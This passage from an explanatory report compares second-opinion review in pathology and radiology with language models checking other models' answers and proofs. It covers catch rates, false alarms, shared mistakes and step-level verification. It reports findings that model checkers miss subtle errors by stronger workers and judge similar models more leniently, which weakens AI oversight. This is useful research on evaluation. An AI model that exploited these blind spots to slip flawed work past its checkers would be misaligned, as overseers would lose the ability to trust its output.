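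Some review policies did harm. Getting second opinions only on initial diagnoses of thick melanoma raised the error rate on lesions that really were thick melanomas from 27.9% to 33.6%. Among those lesions, the policy reviews only correct diagnoses, so it can introduce errors but cannot correct any. It also reduced the number of thinner melanomas that pathologists called thick, which left the overall error rate unchanged. Reviewing only the 43% of readings on which the first pathologist wanted a second opinion worked better. It lowered the overall error rate from 47.9% to 45.5%, most of the improvement achieved by reviewing every reading (44.8%).

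### Breast biopsies, where equals help more

The same method gave a different balance for breast biopsies. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) combined readings of 240 biopsies by 115 pathologists and again compared them with the consensus of three experts. They judged the pathologists' expertise by caseload. The 40 high-volume pathologists read ten or more breast biopsies a week, and the other 75 read fewer.

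Low-volume pathologists working alone were wrong on 26.4% of the breast biopsies, and high-volume pathologists on 21.5%. When high-volume pathologists gave all the opinions, the error rate fell to 14.3%. An expert therefore gained 7.2 points from equally expert colleagues, more than the 4.9 points that separated the two groups. With skin lesions, dermatopathologists gained only 3.8 points from one another, while 12.3 points separated them from general pathologists. A likely reason for the difference is that mistakes on breast biopsies went in both directions (9.9% of single readings were too severe and 14.8% too mild), so a vote could cancel more of them. The biggest improvement still came from giving low-volume pathologists high-volume second and third readers.

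Most American laboratories require a second opinion when the first diagnosis is invasive breast cancer. Reviewing only those cases lowered the overall error rate from 24.7% to 23.9%, a difference that chance could explain, whereas reviewing every case lowered it to 18.1%. Pathologists already diagnosed 96% of invasive cancers correctly, so second readers had few errors to correct. Atypia, abnormal growth that is not cancer, was harder to diagnose. Single readers were wrong on 52.2% of these cases, and the error rate stayed above 34% under every strategy, including the one with only high-volume readers.

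That result matters for studies that treat one specialist's opinion as the truth. In *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014) compared 610 original reports with a single specialist's review. The original pathologists had diagnosed atypical ductal hyperplasia, the best-known form of atypia, in 74 cases, and the specialist confirmed 31. They counted the other 43 as over-diagnosed, even though the specialist upgraded 6 of them to ductal carcinoma in situ, which is more serious. Doctors had sent in all 610 cases for a second opinion, so many were probably hard. Since experienced pathologists often disagree with an expert panel on atypia, some of the 43 original diagnoses may well have been right.

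The panels in the two simulations are a better standard because they were independent of the readings under test. Their diagnoses are still expert opinion, and the panels may share habits with the expert participants. Elmore and colleagues used a panel as the standard, rather than the later course of the disease, because the biopsy and later treatment change that course. Both simulations used one slide per case and second readers who did not know the first diagnosis. In practice, a second pathologist often has more material and often knows the first opinion.

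### Supervising trainees

In teaching hospitals, residents (doctors in specialist training) often report urgent scans at night, and attendings (fully qualified specialists) review the reports the next day. Given the wide skill gap, attendings disagree with surprisingly few of them:

- In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, consultants' final reports differed from trainees' provisional ones in 14% of 1,250 CT scans, with major differences in 6%.
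- A presentation by the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2013), cites a study of 11,908 emergency examinations with major discrepancies in 2.6%. Only 0.3% of those had a significant negative effect on the patient.
- At a hospital in St Louis, attendings disputed 1,482 residents' reports in 17 months. According to *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting*, 661 of these disputes changed the patient's management, most often by adding a follow-up scan, and 50 led to surgery or another procedure. The 661 were 0.62% of all examinations, which implies that attendings disputed about 1.4%.

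The skill gap can almost disappear when the question is narrow enough. In *Performance of overnight on-call radiology residents*, residents reading MRI scans of 377 children for appendicitis agreed with the attending in 97.1% of cases, and agreement did not differ significantly between second-, third- and fourth-year residents.

None of these percentages measures how often the attending's change was wrong. *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* (Yang, Lim and colleagues, 2022), a Korean study, judged residents' readings of 1,132 patients against a partly independent standard, which combined the attending's report with what surgery, endoscopy or other treatment later showed. Residents differed from this standard in 64 cases (5.6%), 30 of them important, such as a missed bleed or a blocked bowel. In 23 of the 30, the resident had not seen the abnormality.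 Second-year residents were wrong in 8.3% of their cases and third-year residents in 3.4%, as one would expect if the gap narrows with training. First-year residents were wrong less often than second-years, at 5.3%, but they had a senior resident's help with 77 of their 187 cases. Because the attending's report was part of the standard, the study cannot give an error rate for attendings.

Supervision also doesn't necessarily bring a trainee's work up to the supervisor's level. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* reports drug errors in about 0.1% of operations at one hospital, with a much higher risk when a supervised resident or intern gave the anaesthetic than when an attending did. The true difference may be smaller, because the data came largely from staff reports and a supervised operation has an extra person to notice and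 report a mistake.

Finn, Metlay and colleagues tested closer supervision in a randomised trial published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018. The trial covered 1,259 patients over nine months on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital. On work rounds, residents and interns (first-year trainees) go through the patients and decide what to do next. Each of 22 attendings spent one period joining the rounds on patients who were already in hospital and another period available but not joining, in random order. Joining rounds is closer to step-by-step review than a second reading is, because the supervisor hears decisions while treatment is still under way.

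The trial also measured errors without relying on the supervisor's opinion. According to the trial's entry on MedPath, a site that lists clinical trials, five research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy logs for harm and near misses. Four physicians then classified each incident without knowing which kind of supervision the team had.

There were 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days with standard supervision (95% confidence interval 85.8 to 133.7) and 91.1 with closer supervision (76.9 to 104.0). This 15% difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21), so the trial neither establishes a benefit nor rules out a useful one. It also does not show that residents need no checking, since attendings were available in both arms. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician at the University of Utah, adds that the training programme puts special weight on residents' autonomy, so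 other hospitals might get a different result.

When an attending joined rounds to supervise more closely, the rounds took no longer, but interns spoke for 55 minutes instead of 64, and the share of residents who felt autonomous fell from 97% to 58%. All of the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they had joined rounds, compared with 80% when they had not.

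## How model checkers fare with weaker and stronger models

With language models, researchers can try every pairing, including a weak checker with a strong worker, a pairing that is rare in medicine. In a crossed design, each model in a set solves the same problems and then judges every model's solutions, including its own. Fifteen models make 225 pairs, which form a grid with a row for each checker and a column for each worker. On the diagonal, each model checks itself, so the skill gap is zero whether the model is weak or strong. If the gap were all that mattered, every pair on the diagonal would do about equally well.

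### Early experiments with model size

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues compared small and large checkers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), before anyone ran a full grid of worker and checker sizes. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The worker wrote 100 solutions to a school mathematics problem, and a verifier trained on marked solutions picked the one it scored highest. A large worker with a small verifier was much more accurate than a small worker with a large verifier. However, final accuracy also reflects the large worker's greater skill before any checking, so this result does not show that the small verifier contributed more.

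The small verifiers were still useful, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that they relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. That would also explain why the 6B verifier's results got worse when it had more than about 400 solutions to choose from, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the checker's contribution separately, using a "generation–verification gap" that is essentially the verifier gain described earlier. In both Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2 model families, the gap grew as the checker got larger and shrank as the worker got larger. Some of the smallest models gained nothing from checking themselves, although they could solve some of the problems.

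A worker that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also divided the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement. With some ways of asking the model for its verdict, this relative gain from self-checking rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model. Later results with newer models suggest the opposite.

### Stronger workers make mistakes that are harder to catch

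Zhou and colleagues ran the full grid with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2B to 72B parameters. They took their problems from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning about a text or a scientific problem.

Strong workers fail mainly on hard problems, while weak workers also fail on easy ones. To keep this difference from distorting the comparison, the researchers calculated catch rates only on problems that every worker got wrong at least once. On the mathematics problems in this set, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Catch rates fell similarly for nearly all the checkers and in all three subjects. False-alarm rates changed much less, staying mostly below 30% and dropping towards zero for the strongest workers.

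Iyengar found the same drift with fixed software tests. For model checkers, Zhou and colleagues propose that weak workers make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or never giving a final answer, while strong workers more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. They had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors, and the share containing them fell as the workers improved. This fits their explanation but does not establish that the lack of surface errors fooled the checkers.

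One problem from the study shows the difference. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly but then counted the odd sums as even and gave the probability as 100%. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction and calculated the correct answer, 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case in which both people pick 2, the only even prime, but made no other mistakes, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted its answer of 25/36.

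The checker evidently could solve the problem, since it did so when it reviewed Llama's solution. In its explanation, it went through GPT-4o's solution stage by stage and approved the faulty claim that both numbers must be odd, so asking for a verdict on each step would not necessarily have helped.

The falling catch rate greatly reduces the value of review. Suppose the checker's false-alarm rate is 10% and the worker can retry until an answer passes. With a catch rate of 68%, a worker that is right 50% of the time rises to 74%. With a catch rate of 17%, a worker that is right 80% of the time rises only to 81%. If the catch rate had stayed at 68%, the better worker would have reached 92%. The better worker gains less partly because it makes fewer mistakes and partly because the checker misses a larger share of them.

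If the checker overwrites instead, with the repair and spoiling rates from the earlier example, the lower catch rate raises the break-even error rate from about 8% to about 27%. Review would then lower the better worker's accuracy, because its error rate of 20% is below break-even.

### Harder problems cause more false alarms

Zhou and colleagues rated each problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 models. As problems got harder, checkers rejected more right answers, but there was no clear trend in how often they caught wrong ones.

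The likely reason is that a checker often solves the problem itself and compares the answers. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. A small Qwen model correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o, as checker, agreed that Bob chooses from six balls and that two of them give the desired result, which makes 1/3, but it rejected that answer because its own was 1/5.

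GPT-4.1-mini searched GPT-4o's reviews for mistakes of this kind and found one in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems, so the checker's own wrong solution is a major cause but accounts for fewer than half of them. Some false alarms may reflect a debatable answer key. In one logic problem, the premises include that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer key gives "uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that answer in favour of "no", as many people would.

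A checker that compares the worker's answer with its own can do worse than guessing when there are few options. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks the same wrong one, so it rejects every right answer. When the worker is wrong, it picks the same option as the checker about half the time, and the checker accepts those answers. The catch rate is about 50% and the false-alarm rate is 100%, so every answer that passes is wrong. Zhou and colleagues explain their checkers' results on the hardest reasoning questions this way. On those questions, balanced accuracy (the average of the catch rate and the share of right answers accepted) fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

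Unlike the other checkers, two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering caught more mistakes on easy problems than on hard ones. They also raised more false alarms on hard problems and missed more of the mistakes made by strong workers, as the others did.

### When a stronger checker helps

Averaged over all problems, models that solve more also check better, but how much better depends on the problems' difficulty. Balanced accuracy follows pass rate most closely on medium problems, which the 15 models solve 40–50% of the time on average. Even there, a model that solves many more problems checks only slightly better. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the medium mathematics problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a model that solved about 50% had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

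On mathematics problems with an average pass rate of 20–30%, greater skill at solving made almost no difference to checking accuracy. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of them and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as checkers. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. A skill gap measured by pass rates would be close to zero for that pair and would not reflect this difference.

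Zhou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy rises when a checker filters a worker's answers. With GPT-4o as checker, gains were largest for weak-to-medium workers, whose mistakes are common and fairly easy to spot. On 181 mathematics problems with average pass rates of 70–80%, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma 2 27B before filtering and 2.5 points below it after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. This was one of the better results. Over all the problems in a subject, filtering usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weak and a strong worker.

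The researchers then replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the checker. The weaker checker did nearly as well on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong workers, because neither checker helped much in those cases. Gains there were at most about 10 points and often smaller. Using the better checker made the most difference with weaker workers and problems of medium difficulty.

A strong model can also solve the problems itself, which worked better than checking for the skin biopsies and for Reitich's Llama and Mistral. Here, solving and checking gave almost the same accuracy. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time when it solved them itself. Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o had filtered its answers. GPT-4o used an average of 482 tokens to solve a problem and 193 to check an answer, so using it as the checker required less output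 from the expensive model. Whether this saves money depends on the cost of running the small model, which wrote 551 tokens per answer.

A trial can identify which good pairing of worker and checker uses the least compute. In one experiment, researchers measured Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy in judging marked answers from Gemma 2 models of three sizes. It judged the 2B model's answers most accurately on easy problems, the 9B's on medium ones and the 27B's on hard ones, so they chose those pairings. On new problems, the pairings were good compromises between accuracy and compute.

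### Equal skill and shared mistakes

Two equally skilled models may fail on different problems or on the same ones. Suppose a worker and a checker each solve 60 of 100 problems, and the checker accepts the worker's answer only if it matches its own.

| How the two models' mistakes relate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fail on unrelated problems and never give the same wrong answer | 36 | 0 | 100% |
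| They fail on unrelated problems but give the same wrong answer whenever both fail | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| They fail on the same problems and give the same wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The skill gap is zero in every row, but the gain ranges from 40 points to zero. A weaker checker that solved only 40 of the problems would reject more right answers, but it would still catch every wrong one if its mistakes were as unrelated to the worker's as in the first row. Real checkers also read the worker's reasoning, so their results will be less extreme. Likewise, equally expert pathologists helped one another more with breast biopsies than with skin lesions.

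Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as smaller versions of Qwen3), and those of models from other families. They tested 37 models with 0.5B to 72B parameters on nine sets of problems, with 21 models in the main comparison. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked themselves and usually largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or others in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

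They measured similarity more directly by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how close two models' lists were on average. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. In the 108 pairs from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose. In the 24 pairs within a family, gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

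These comparisons do not fully separate similarity from skill. When a strong model checks itself, the worker is also strong, so the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that the catch rate would be low even without any bias. When the same model checks models from other families, many of the workers are weaker and their mistakes are easier to spot. Some of the advantage of checking across families may therefore come from the checker being more skilled than the worker. The families also overlap, because the four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained further on the output of DeepSeek's R1.

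Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, deal with part of this problem by adjusting for the worker's accuracy. They start from an older measure called error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

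If two models each solve 60% of problems and succeed or fail independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 52% of problems. Error consistency is therefore zero in the first two rows of the table, although a checker is far more useful in the first. The researchers' own measure, CAPA, counts two wrong answers as agreement only when they are the same, and also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. If the problems had four options and the models were certain of their answers, CAPA would be about −0.09 in the first row, 0.18 in the second and 1 in the third.

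"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" had nine models judge 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. It measured the similarity between judge and worker with CAPA, which compares two models' mistakes, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges rated a larger share of answers as correct when the worker was more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model got 51% of the multiple-choice versions right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

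After Goel and colleagues adjusted for the worker's accuracy, the correlation was lower but still present for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. This is better evidence that similarity has an effect than a comparison of model families, but it is still a correlation. The outcome also combines verdicts on correct and incorrect work, so a judge can give a similar worker a higher score either by missing more of its mistakes or by raising fewer false alarms.

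They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. A second model of equal skill may therefore be less useful as a checker for highly accurate models than for less accurate ones, even if it comes from another developer.

### Reasoning training and self-checking

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after the further training that teaches them to follow instructions and reason through problems. This training raised average accuracy by 8.2% for the Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for the Qwen3 models. Afterward, the models gained less from checking their own answers and accepted more of their own wrong ones, but they were more useful as checkers for models from other families.

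The result for other families is easier to interpret because the workers stayed largely the same while the checkers improved. In self-checking, training changed both the worker and the checker. The trained models left fewer mistakes to find, and the remaining ones were probably subtler.

Some models also check their work while solving, so another check may find little new. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Only Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from a separate self-check. Counting phrases is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything, but the difference is very large.

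This may explain the conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that the relative gain from self-checking grew with training compute. They used older models without the further training, and those models probably seldom checked their work unprompted. Both studies agree with Zhou and colleagues that better checkers generally help a given worker more, but they differ on what happens as a model that checks its own work improves.

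### Differences between tasks

Self-checking does little for questions of fact, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. Song and colleagues tested four Qwen2 models on trivia questions, and none gained as much as one point. The largest answered 41% correctly, so it had plenty of room to improve.

A checker from another model family may know different facts, so this result may not apply to all pairs. Zhou and colleagues found gains on college-level knowledge questions with GPT-4o as the checker, and the gains again peaked with weak-to-medium workers. But many of those questions also require reasoning.

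Filtering can help much more on puzzles. A sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, since the checker only has to look for repeated numbers. On four-by-four sudokus, Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% without filtering, and filtering its own answers added 17 percentage points, almost tripling its accuracy. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that even an easy check takes some reasoning ability, and that models had probably seen far fewer checked sudokus than checked mathematics problems in training.

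Lu and colleagues found a similar division among their nine sets of problems. Gains were higher for sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of school and competition mathematics problems than for common knowledge, social science and natural science. Gains were also low for matrix multiplication, perhaps because a model that checks the product tends to repeat the multiplication.

They also found that checking by other models helped more on the tasks that models solved more often. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found little benefit on very easy problems. The results may differ because they averaged over whole tasks, while Zhou and colleagues sorted individual problems. Workers as small as 0.5B make many mistakes for a checker to catch, even on an easy task.

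### Tests with newer models

Both grids consist of models released in 2025 or earlier, and no open model in either is larger than 72B. Zhou and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated their main mathematics tests with Qwen3-235B, and when they tried two other prompts, one of which told the checker to verify the solution step by step. However, the checkers still judged whole solutions, and every question had a known answer, so the results do not show how well a checker would judge work that nobody can yet mark.

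Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, tested part of the grid with a newer checker. Small models of 4B to 12B answered each problem four times. If the answers differed, a checker reviewed them and could overrule the majority. The researchers gave the same answers and instructions to two checkers, the worker itself and gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. In a further test, gpt-oss-120b judged the answers freely instead of filling in a checklist.

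| Share of problems right | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Engineering entrance exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four answers | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Worker checks itself, with checklist | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, with checklist | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks freely | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Perfect choice among the four answers | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

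Self-checking lowered accuracy on all three sets, although the drop on the entrance exam could be due to chance. The workers accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, which would be enough for a gain if they just retried. But here the checker has to improve on a vote that is already informative. In an early set of school problems, answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for answers with one vote.

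To overrule a three-to-one majority, a checker must therefore be about 32 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If the votes split two, one and one, this ratio must be about 10 to justify choosing an answer with one vote. The workers' ratios were only 1.6 on school mathematics and 1.3 on competition mathematics. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b was between 12 and 49, and most of the majorities that model overruled were weak. The checker in the earlier worked example has a ratio of 2.25 (0.9 divided by 0.4), so it would help a worker that retries but should not overrule either kind of majority.

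The workers often looked at the right part of a problem and still misread it. In one problem, a girl earned $4 each time she mowed the lawn after the first four. The worker quoted this condition word for word and then approved a solution that included pay for every mowing.

Agrawal and colleagues can't say which of the stronger checker's advantages mattered, because gpt-oss-120b differs from the workers in size, family and reasoning training. It had also helped to vet half of the problems, though it raised accuracy on the other half too. The researchers didn't test how well gpt-oss-120b solves the problems alone, so it might have done even better without the workers.

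*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on model-written olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. It did not vary the worker systematically. The checkers' average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the four smaller models missed flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher than Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

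When gpt-oss-120b passed a flawed proof, it sometimes repeated the faulty argument as if it were sound, and sometimes filled a gap with its own reasoning and then treated the proof as complete. These errors resemble Qwen2.5-72B's approval of the claim about primes. Naik and colleagues found that a smaller model could often avoid them with different instructions. One useful instruction was to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. Combining 12 reviews and requiring 8 approvals raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set, which made it competitive with the larger models there. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from how it checked rather than from a lack of mathematical skill, though it needed 12 reviews to catch up.

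In both studies, stricter instructions increased false alarms. Agrawal and colleagues' checklist required the checker to quote each fact a solution relied on and confirm each condition. The checker then passed 86.7% of right answers on school mathematics but only 25% on the entrance exam, and the researchers could not establish why. Naik and colleagues' strict step-by-step prompt reduced missed errors almost to zero for most models, but largely by making them reject sound proofs. With that prompt, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step checker may reject a passage that looks wrong alone but makes sense in the whole proof.

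## Whether checking a step is easier than doing it

Some tasks have verification asymmetry, meaning that checking an answer takes less skill or effort than producing it. Sudoku and factoring are examples. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes patience, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that 83 × 97 equals 8,051.

Checking a step is no easier than doing it when the step is a question of fact. For example, IFRS 16, an international accounting standard, allows a simplified treatment of leases that last 12 months or less. A checker who has never learned this limit cannot tell that 12 months is right and 18 is wrong without looking it up.

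The asymmetry also depends on what the worker claims. Suppose the worker says that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself. This is true, but it gives the checker no factors to multiply. Without a shortcut, the checker must try all 24 primes up to 89, just as the worker did. Proofs contain many similar claims, such as claims that something does not exist or that a list of cases is complete.

### What dividing the work into steps changes

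A step checker has to judge each step but does not have to find the route from one to the next. How much skill this saves varies from step to step. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write test questions, one of them about a company that leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. The company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the task is to show the effect on its 2023 accounts. One could set out the answer like this:

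1. Telephones are low-value assets, so the simplified treatment applies and the company spreads the cost evenly.
2. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year.
3. The lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense is $7,875.
4. The company has already paid $3,000, so it records another $4,875 as owing.

Anyone with a calculator can check steps 2 to 4, but step 1 needs someone who knows the accounting rules. Dividing the answer into steps lets a less skilled checker handle steps 2 to 4 and refer step 1 to an accountant, though it doesn't make step 1 any easier to check.

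A checker who reads steps one at a time can miss a mistake that lies between them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes an olympiad solution that first shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later passage treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. The error is easy to spot when the two statements are side by side, but the later passage may look fine alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini did worse when it graded each step in isolation than when it checked short passages that came with their premises.

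Step review also adds little when a review of the whole already catches most errors. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a review of the whole proof found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs, which left only two for a step check to catch.

### Kinds of step error

| Kind of error | Example | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Locally wrong step | (x − 16 + 100) − 25 = x + 44 | Redo the calculation |
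| Missing case | A proof about all positive numbers covers only whole numbers | Work out which cases exist |
| Unjustified claim | "The second case is similar", with no argument | Supply the argument and see whether it holds |
| Poor plan made of valid steps | A proof that there are infinitely many primes correctly identifies 1,000 of them | Judge whether the steps can reach the goal |

A locally wrong step should be the easiest to catch, but the checker has to redo it. The sum in the table, which should come to x + 59, is from *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-8B accepted x + 44 because it repeated the solution's calculation instead of doing its own. To make the model stricter, the researchers adjusted the numbers that represent its internal state just before it assesses each step. The model then recalculated the sum and found the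 mistake, so it already had the skill. Making this adjustment for every solution caught more mistakes but also raised more false alarms.

A missing case is harder to catch because no step contains it. The people who graded the solutions in Hard2Verify, a benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, had to mark the conclusion that relied on the missing case as wrong. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a number into a whole part and a fraction, dealt with odd whole parts, and missed a case where the whole part was even. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, approved the step. To notice the gap, a checker has to work out the full list of cases, which is part of solving the problem.

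A claim may be true even if the solution doesn't justify it. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal for one input and then treated them as equal for all inputs, and Seed-OSS-36B approved that too. When a solution said that a new result followed by a similar argument, the human markers had to confirm that the argument still worked for the new result. This can take as much skill as writing the step properly.

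A checker who looks only at whether each step is valid will find no fault in a poor plan made of valid steps until the conclusion. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) attributes 43.6% of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs to errors of strategy and 27.7% to errors of reasoning. Strategy errors include more than poor plans made of valid steps, but detecting them also requires looking at the whole argument, and the checkers in the study struggled with failures of that kind. Being able to avoid an error when writing a proof also didn't guarantee being able to detect it in someone else's.

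*GPRM* (2026) describes a step checker designed for this problem. It checks whether a step is valid, whether it still serves the original question, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. The last check requires the later steps, so the worker has to finish the solution before the checker can judge its beginning, which removes the main benefit of early review.

### Strong and weak checkers on Hard2Verify

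GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the benchmark's 200 solutions to 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marking a solution took 90 minutes on average, even though the 52 markers had the official solutions and could use software. The markers judged 1,080 of the 1,860 steps right and 780 wrong, and found 42 solutions entirely right. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers, giving them the problems and solutions but not the official answers. The table shows some of these models, with a checker that passes everything for comparison.

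| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Right steps flagged | Combined score | Verdicts that match the human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 85.8 | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 83.1 | 84.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.7% | 5.5% | 74.6 | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 60.4 | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% | 8.1% | 51.8 | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 24.7 | 63.0% |
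| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 18.4 | 61.4% |
| Passing every step | 0% | 0% | 0 | 58.1% |

Weak checkers pass nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B flagged about 96 of the 1,860 steps and was right about 79 of them. A checker like this rarely flags correct steps, but it misses nine in ten mistakes.

Pandit and colleagues also had the checkers find the first wrong step in each solution, or report that there was none. ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark with mostly easier problems and weaker workers, uses the same task. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best result in the comparison, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, because it found the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

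These falls reflect more than a wider skill gap. Hard2Verify also has stricter marking and many more questions that call for a proof instead of a short answer. Many process reward models score a step by whether it could lead to the right final answer, which works poorly for proofs.

Noticing that a solution is flawed is easier than finding where it goes wrong. When GPT-5 judged every step, it flagged something in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 107. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *FindTheFlaws* that explaining a flaw can be harder still. They collected arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model explained what was wrong in 40% of cases, compared with 26% for human experts. Some of these flaws may be open to dispute, since the experts seldom agreed on them.

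### Step-by-step prompts, longer thought and repeated votes

A checker can find the first wrong step by looking for it directly, or by judging every step and taking the first one it rejects. On Hard2Verify, judging every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6 and GPT-4.1's from 21.3 to 11.9. Stronger checkers tended to gain and weaker ones to lose, with exceptions in both directions, including a gain of 12.5 points for the small model gpt-oss-20b. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step makes a checker inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the checker is good at judging steps.

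Seed-OSS-36B's result may have another explanation. When the model gave a verdict on every step, it found the first error in about 20% of flawed solutions instead of 30%, but it also rejected only 2% of correct solutions instead of 12%. The average of its accuracy on flawed and correct solutions hardly changed, so the prompt seems to have made it more lenient without making it much worse at telling good work from bad. Naik and colleagues' strict step-by-step prompt had the opposite effect.

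Thinking for longer helped more consistently. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the step-level score of gpt-oss-20b from 59.7 to 70.9 and that of gpt-oss-120b from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick reviews by gpt-oss-20b was hardly better than one quick review. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to the checker having to work through the steps in order, which makes one careful reading more useful than many rushed ones.

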